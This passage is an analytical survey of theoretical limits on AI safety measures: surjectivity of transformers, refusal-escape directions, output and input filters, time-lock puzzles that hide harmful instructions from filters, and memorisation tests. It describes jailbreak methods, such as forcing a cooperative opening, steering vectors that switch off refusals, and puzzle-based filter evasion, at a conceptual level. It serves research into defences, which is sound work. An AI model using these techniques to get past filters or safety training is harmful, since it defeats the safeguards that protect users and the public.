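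If the number of inputs and the number of layers are both fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions on which it is linear, and linear programming, a standard method, can check each region quickly. The number of regions grows at most roughly as n^((ℓ−1)d), where n is the number of units per layer, ℓ the number of layers and d the number of inputs. With 100 units per layer and three layers, this bound is about 10^8 for two inputs and 10^40 for ten. Under a common assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, no method can do much better in the worst case.

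### What hardness means for attackers and defenders

Assuming P ≠ NP, these results rule out a fast verifier that gives the right answer for every ReLU network. They also rule out a fast attack that always finds a forbidden output when one exists, since such an attack would solve the same problem.

But worst-case hardness doesn't guarantee that any particular model is hard to attack, because a problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy in most of the cases that come up. Cryptography needs problems that are hard for nearly every randomly chosen key, and no theorem here shows anything similar for trained networks. Gradient descent worked easily on GPT-2, and in the competition a simple attack found most of the known counterexamples. A defender has to exclude every input that works, since an attacker needs only one.

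Defenders can train a network to be easier to verify, for example by including interval bounds in the training loss. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained this way. One classified 83.5 per cent of its test images correctly, and for 66.0 per cent a verifier could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 per colour value would alter the correct answer. A wider version classified 85.4 per cent correctly, but the share with a proof fell to 60.3 per cent. The wider network may not be easier to fool, because the verifier ran out of time on 14.3 per cent of its images, compared with 6.6 per cent for the narrower one.

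## When does an existing input become a practical danger?

Jiang and Haghtalab argue that safety training alone cannot make a surjective model safe. Their argument has three steps:

1. A pre-normalised transformer is surjective whatever weights training gives it.
2. Safety training only changes the weights, so every harmful output still has an input that produces it.
3. An attacker with enough information and computing power can therefore elicit any harmful output.

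The first two steps hold if the attacker can choose the input vectors freely. The third does not specify how much information and computing power the attacker needs, or whether the attacker gains anything by succeeding.

### Reach is not capability

The identity function, which returns its input unchanged, is surjective but harmless, because it outputs dangerous instructions only when the input already contains them. A stack of transformer blocks with all weights set to zero is exactly this function. The theorem covers both this stack and a model trained on internet text, so we cannot determine whether a network is dangerous from its surjectivity.

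Jiang and Haghtalab accept this. They want to separate the risk that an attacker can elicit a behaviour from the risk that the model has dangerous skills. They add that developers mostly apply safety training to models that are already very capable, which makes the identity function a poor comparison. That is fair, but it means the danger depends on what the model has learned and how easily someone can elicit it, neither of which the theorem measures.

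### What the attacker already knows

To search for an input that produces a particular text, an attacker must already have that text. Jiang and Haghtalab compare this to asking a model to repeat what the user says. The result may embarrass the developer, but the attacker can't use the search to learn anything new, such as a stranger's address or the details of a weapon.

An attacker who targets a robot wants the movement itself. They may know exactly which path a drone must take to hit an object at a destructive speed, and lack only control of the drone. Similarly, an attacker who targets a language model that can make payments or delete files may know the exact command and lack only the permission to run it.

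Attackers can also gain information from a text model if they need to fix only part of the output. In many known attacks, the attacker forces a cooperative opening that contains no information, and the model continues with material the attacker did not have. The range of outputs the network can reach explains at most the opening. The rest comes from what the model learned in training. An untrained network forced to begin the same way would continue with gibberish. Jiang and Haghtalab leave open how much of an output an attacker must fix, or how many attempts it takes, before the model supplies the rest.

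Some attackers can recognise a correct answer without being able to write it, for example by testing whether a program runs. Searching a capable model's inputs can help them a great deal, because the model produces sensible answers far more often than random guessing would. The identity function gives them no such help, because searching its inputs is the same as guessing the answer.

### Which inputs an attacker can supply

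The theorem requires that the attacker can freely choose the input vectors, which chat users cannot do. Those who can choose them usually run the model on their own computers, where they can also retrain it or, as Mishra and colleagues note, switch off its refusals with a single steering vector. So the theorem applies most directly to attackers who have easier options. Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal of Jiang and Haghtalab, but Mishra and colleagues come close when they warn that control over a model's internals does not establish that it is vulnerable to prompts.

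The attacker also has to find the input. Jiang and Haghtalab reply that attackers need to succeed only some of the time, and they take the large number of known jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) as a sign that the computation required is rarely the obstacle. These jailbreaks are good evidence that models are vulnerable, but they only weakly support surjectivity as the reason, since most of them are ordinary text.

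Finally, the input may have to look normal. If an attacker can make only small changes, developers can sometimes limit the damage. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves a bound on how often such attacks succeed. For example, if no change below a certain size alters the output for 95 per cent of inputs, then under the paper's assumptions, attacks restricted to such changes succeed on at most 5 per cent of inputs. Jailbreaks can rewrite the whole prompt, so the bound does not cover them.

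### Why safety training leaves gaps

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, give a different theoretical reason to doubt that training can remove every jailbreak. They look for what they call refusal-escape directions, which are small changes to a harmful request that move the model from refusing towards answering without changing how harmful it rates the request.

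Suppose a model computes a number h for the harmfulness of a request and a number s for its style, and refuses whenever h is greater than s. It refuses a request with h = 2 and s = 1. If the user changes the style so that s = 3, the model answers, although h is still 2. If refusals depended on h alone, this change of style would not affect the model's decision.

Chen and colleagues prove that in pre-normalised transformers, several parts of the network, including the normalisation steps and residual connections, contribute to these directions unless special conditions hold. To remove the directions completely, the attention layers and per-position networks would have to cancel all these contributions while still producing good answers to harmless requests. Chen and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

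The theorem concerns small changes to embedding vectors and assumes that, near any given request, only certain directions affect the model's estimate of how harmful it is. A refusal-escape direction may have too little effect to turn a refusal into an answer, or may not correspond to any text. So the theorem gives a reason why gaps are hard to close completely, but doesn't establish how large they are.

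### A model with a filter is a different function

Jiang and Haghtalab contrast safety training with filtering. Training builds restrictions into the weights and adds no delay when the model runs. A filter is a separate program that checks the prompt or the reply and can block it. They take surjectivity as further evidence that training alone is not a sufficient defence.

If M is the model and an output filter checks its replies, the whole system computes

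reply = M(x) if the filter accepts M(x), and a refusal otherwise

This system can never produce a reply that the filter rejects, even if M is surjective. A perfect filter would make every harmful output unreachable. With an imperfect filter, the system can still produce any harmful output that M can produce and the filter accepts. If M is surjective, that means every harmful output the filter accepts.

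Filtering prompts is harder than filtering outputs in one respect, because several inputs can lead to the same output. The layer x − 4x/√(x² + 1), for instance, produces 0.5 from three different inputs. An input filter would have to block all three, while an output filter only has to recognise 0.5. But an input filter can stop a request before the model runs.

### Misses and false alarms

*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) proves that when a filter reads the whole conversation, the rate at which it misses harmful cases limits how often an attacker can succeed, and the rate at which it blocks harmless ones limits how much help honest users lose.

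The miss rate in this theorem is the probability that the filter misses the unsafe conversation it handles worst. The only source of chance is the filter's own randomness. A deterministic filter that misses even one unsafe conversation therefore has a miss rate of 100 per cent, and the theorem guarantees nothing about it, even if it catches 99.9 per cent of a test set.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) measured average error rates for a filter that scores how harmful each prompt is. A stricter threshold let fewer harmful prompts through but blocked more legitimate ones. The threshold made less difference on AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, than on the harmful prompts in XSTest, which were harder for the filter to classify. A developer who tested only on AdvBench could easily think the choice of threshold unimportant. In total, the input filter blocked 662 of 970 prompts,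 the model itself refused 15, an output filter blocked 13 replies, and the remaining 280 prompts received an answer.

False alarms matter because most users are harmless. Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful, and a filter correctly classifies 99 per cent of both harmful and harmless requests. It stops 990 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, about ten harmless for each harmful one.

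### One model with two sets of safeguards

According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the AI company Anthropic sells the same network as two products with different safeguards. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. The network can reach the same outputs in both products, so the difference in risk comes from the safeguards and from who has access.

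Some of these safeguards switch to another model instead of refusing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which announced an earlier version, explains that a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers queries on some topics. If Opus 4.8 is a pre-normalised transformer, it is surjective too. The switch makes the system safer because Opus 4.8 is less capable, again not because it can reach fewer outputs.

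Anthropic made these safeguards cautious and expected them to catch some harmless requests. They triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update meant to reduce false alarms had cut the number of switches on biology questions by about 85 per cent. The number of switches alone doesn't show whether a filter has become more accurate or just more lenient, because that also depends on how many harmful requests it misses. For version 5.1, Anthropic again accepted that its filters would block some harmless uses, and it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

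An attack that a filter misses can have serious consequences for a developer. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls, and that a new filter in Fable 5 blocks this technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Because an attacker can try many times, the share of attackers who fail can be lower than the share of attempts blocked. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may notice the attacker long before the hundredth.

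### Can a filter catch everything?

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that filters also have limits. They use a cryptographic tool called a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to open, with no shortcuts. They construct a language model that opens a puzzle hidden in its prompt and follows the harmful instruction inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot open the puzzle or distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

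A filter given more time could solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues reply that a developer with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter in place of the model. They also prove a result about output filters that holds even if the filter runs longer than the model, but they choose both the model and the definition of harm to suit the proof.

All these theorems rest on cryptographic assumptions, and they show that *some* models defeat every efficient filter. Ball and colleagues admit that their models may be contrived. Their broader conclusion, that external filters cannot make AI safe, goes further than the proofs, because a model not built to open hidden puzzles may be much easier to filter. The theorems do rule out a general filtering method that works on every model without looking inside it.

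*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes the more sweeping claim that some harmful prompts will get past any set of safeguards. It bases this on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. But the unprovable statement in the proof is that every program that outputs a certain prompt is longer than some number n, which concerns the prompt's complexity rather than its harmfulness. Blocking harmful prompts doesn't require proving statements of this kind, since a filter that blocks every prompt blocks all the harmful ones.

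Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that safety training mostly makes harmful outputs rarer without removing them, and they tested whether filters could remove the rest. As they allowed the filters more computation, the measured rate of harmful replies fell, then levelled off above zero for every model. But they identified harmful replies by keywords, so some of the replies still counted as harmful may be harmless text that contains a listed word. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for a lower limit on the rate of replies that are actually harmful.

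Developers can use training and filtering together. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) studies how to train a model to work well with its filter. If a filter makes most of its mistakes on borderline replies, for example, a model that rarely writes such replies will cause fewer mistakes.

### What elicited text proves about memory

People who suspect that a model has stored a copyrighted or private text often try to make the model reproduce it. Jiang and Haghtalab's experiment shows that this test can mislead, because GPT-2 produced sentences published years after it was trained. The search chose a separate input vector for every token, so the input could encode the whole sentence.

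A useful test is therefore to compare the length of the prompt with the length of the text. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) defines the adversarial compression ratio as

number of tokens in the text / number of tokens in the shortest prompt that elicits it exactly

If a 10-token prompt elicits a 60-token text, the ratio is at least 6. The paper suggests treating a text as memorised if the ratio is above 1. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, compares the idea to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given text. The prompt corresponds to the program.

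A threshold of 1 may be too low for ordinary prose, because a language model can predict much of it without having seen it. Suppose that, given the model's predictions, each token of a 60-token passage takes an average of 4 bits to specify, or 240 bits in total. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a 16-token prompt carries about 250 bits, so in principle it could specify the passage, at a ratio of 60/16 = 3.75, even if the model had never seen it.

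The compression paper also considers a stricter threshold, the ratio that an ordinary compression program achieves on the same text. But such programs predict prose much worse than language models do. A better control would be to run the same search on similar texts published after the model's training. If those texts need equally short prompts, the original result is not evidence of memorisation.

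The choice of prompt matters even for very short texts. A ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits, and three freely chosen tokens carry about 47. Someone who already knows the number could search for three odd tokens that make the model write it, but success would be little evidence that the model had memorized it. If the model gives the right number the first time someone asks for it by the owner's name, a lucky guess is very unlikely.

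A short, natural prompt can also give strong evidence that a model has memorized a longer text. Suppose a tester enters only the headline and first sentence of an article, and the model writes the next 50 tokens word for word. Even if a model that had never seen the article guessed each token correctly half the time, it would get all 50 right with a probability of about 10^−15. The tester must also rule out that the software looked the article up online. If other websites quote the passage, the model may have learned it from one of them instead of the original article.

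A failed test is much weaker evidence because the compression ratio depends on the shortest prompt that works, and a search may miss that prompt. A model may therefore have stored a text that no tester manages to elicit.
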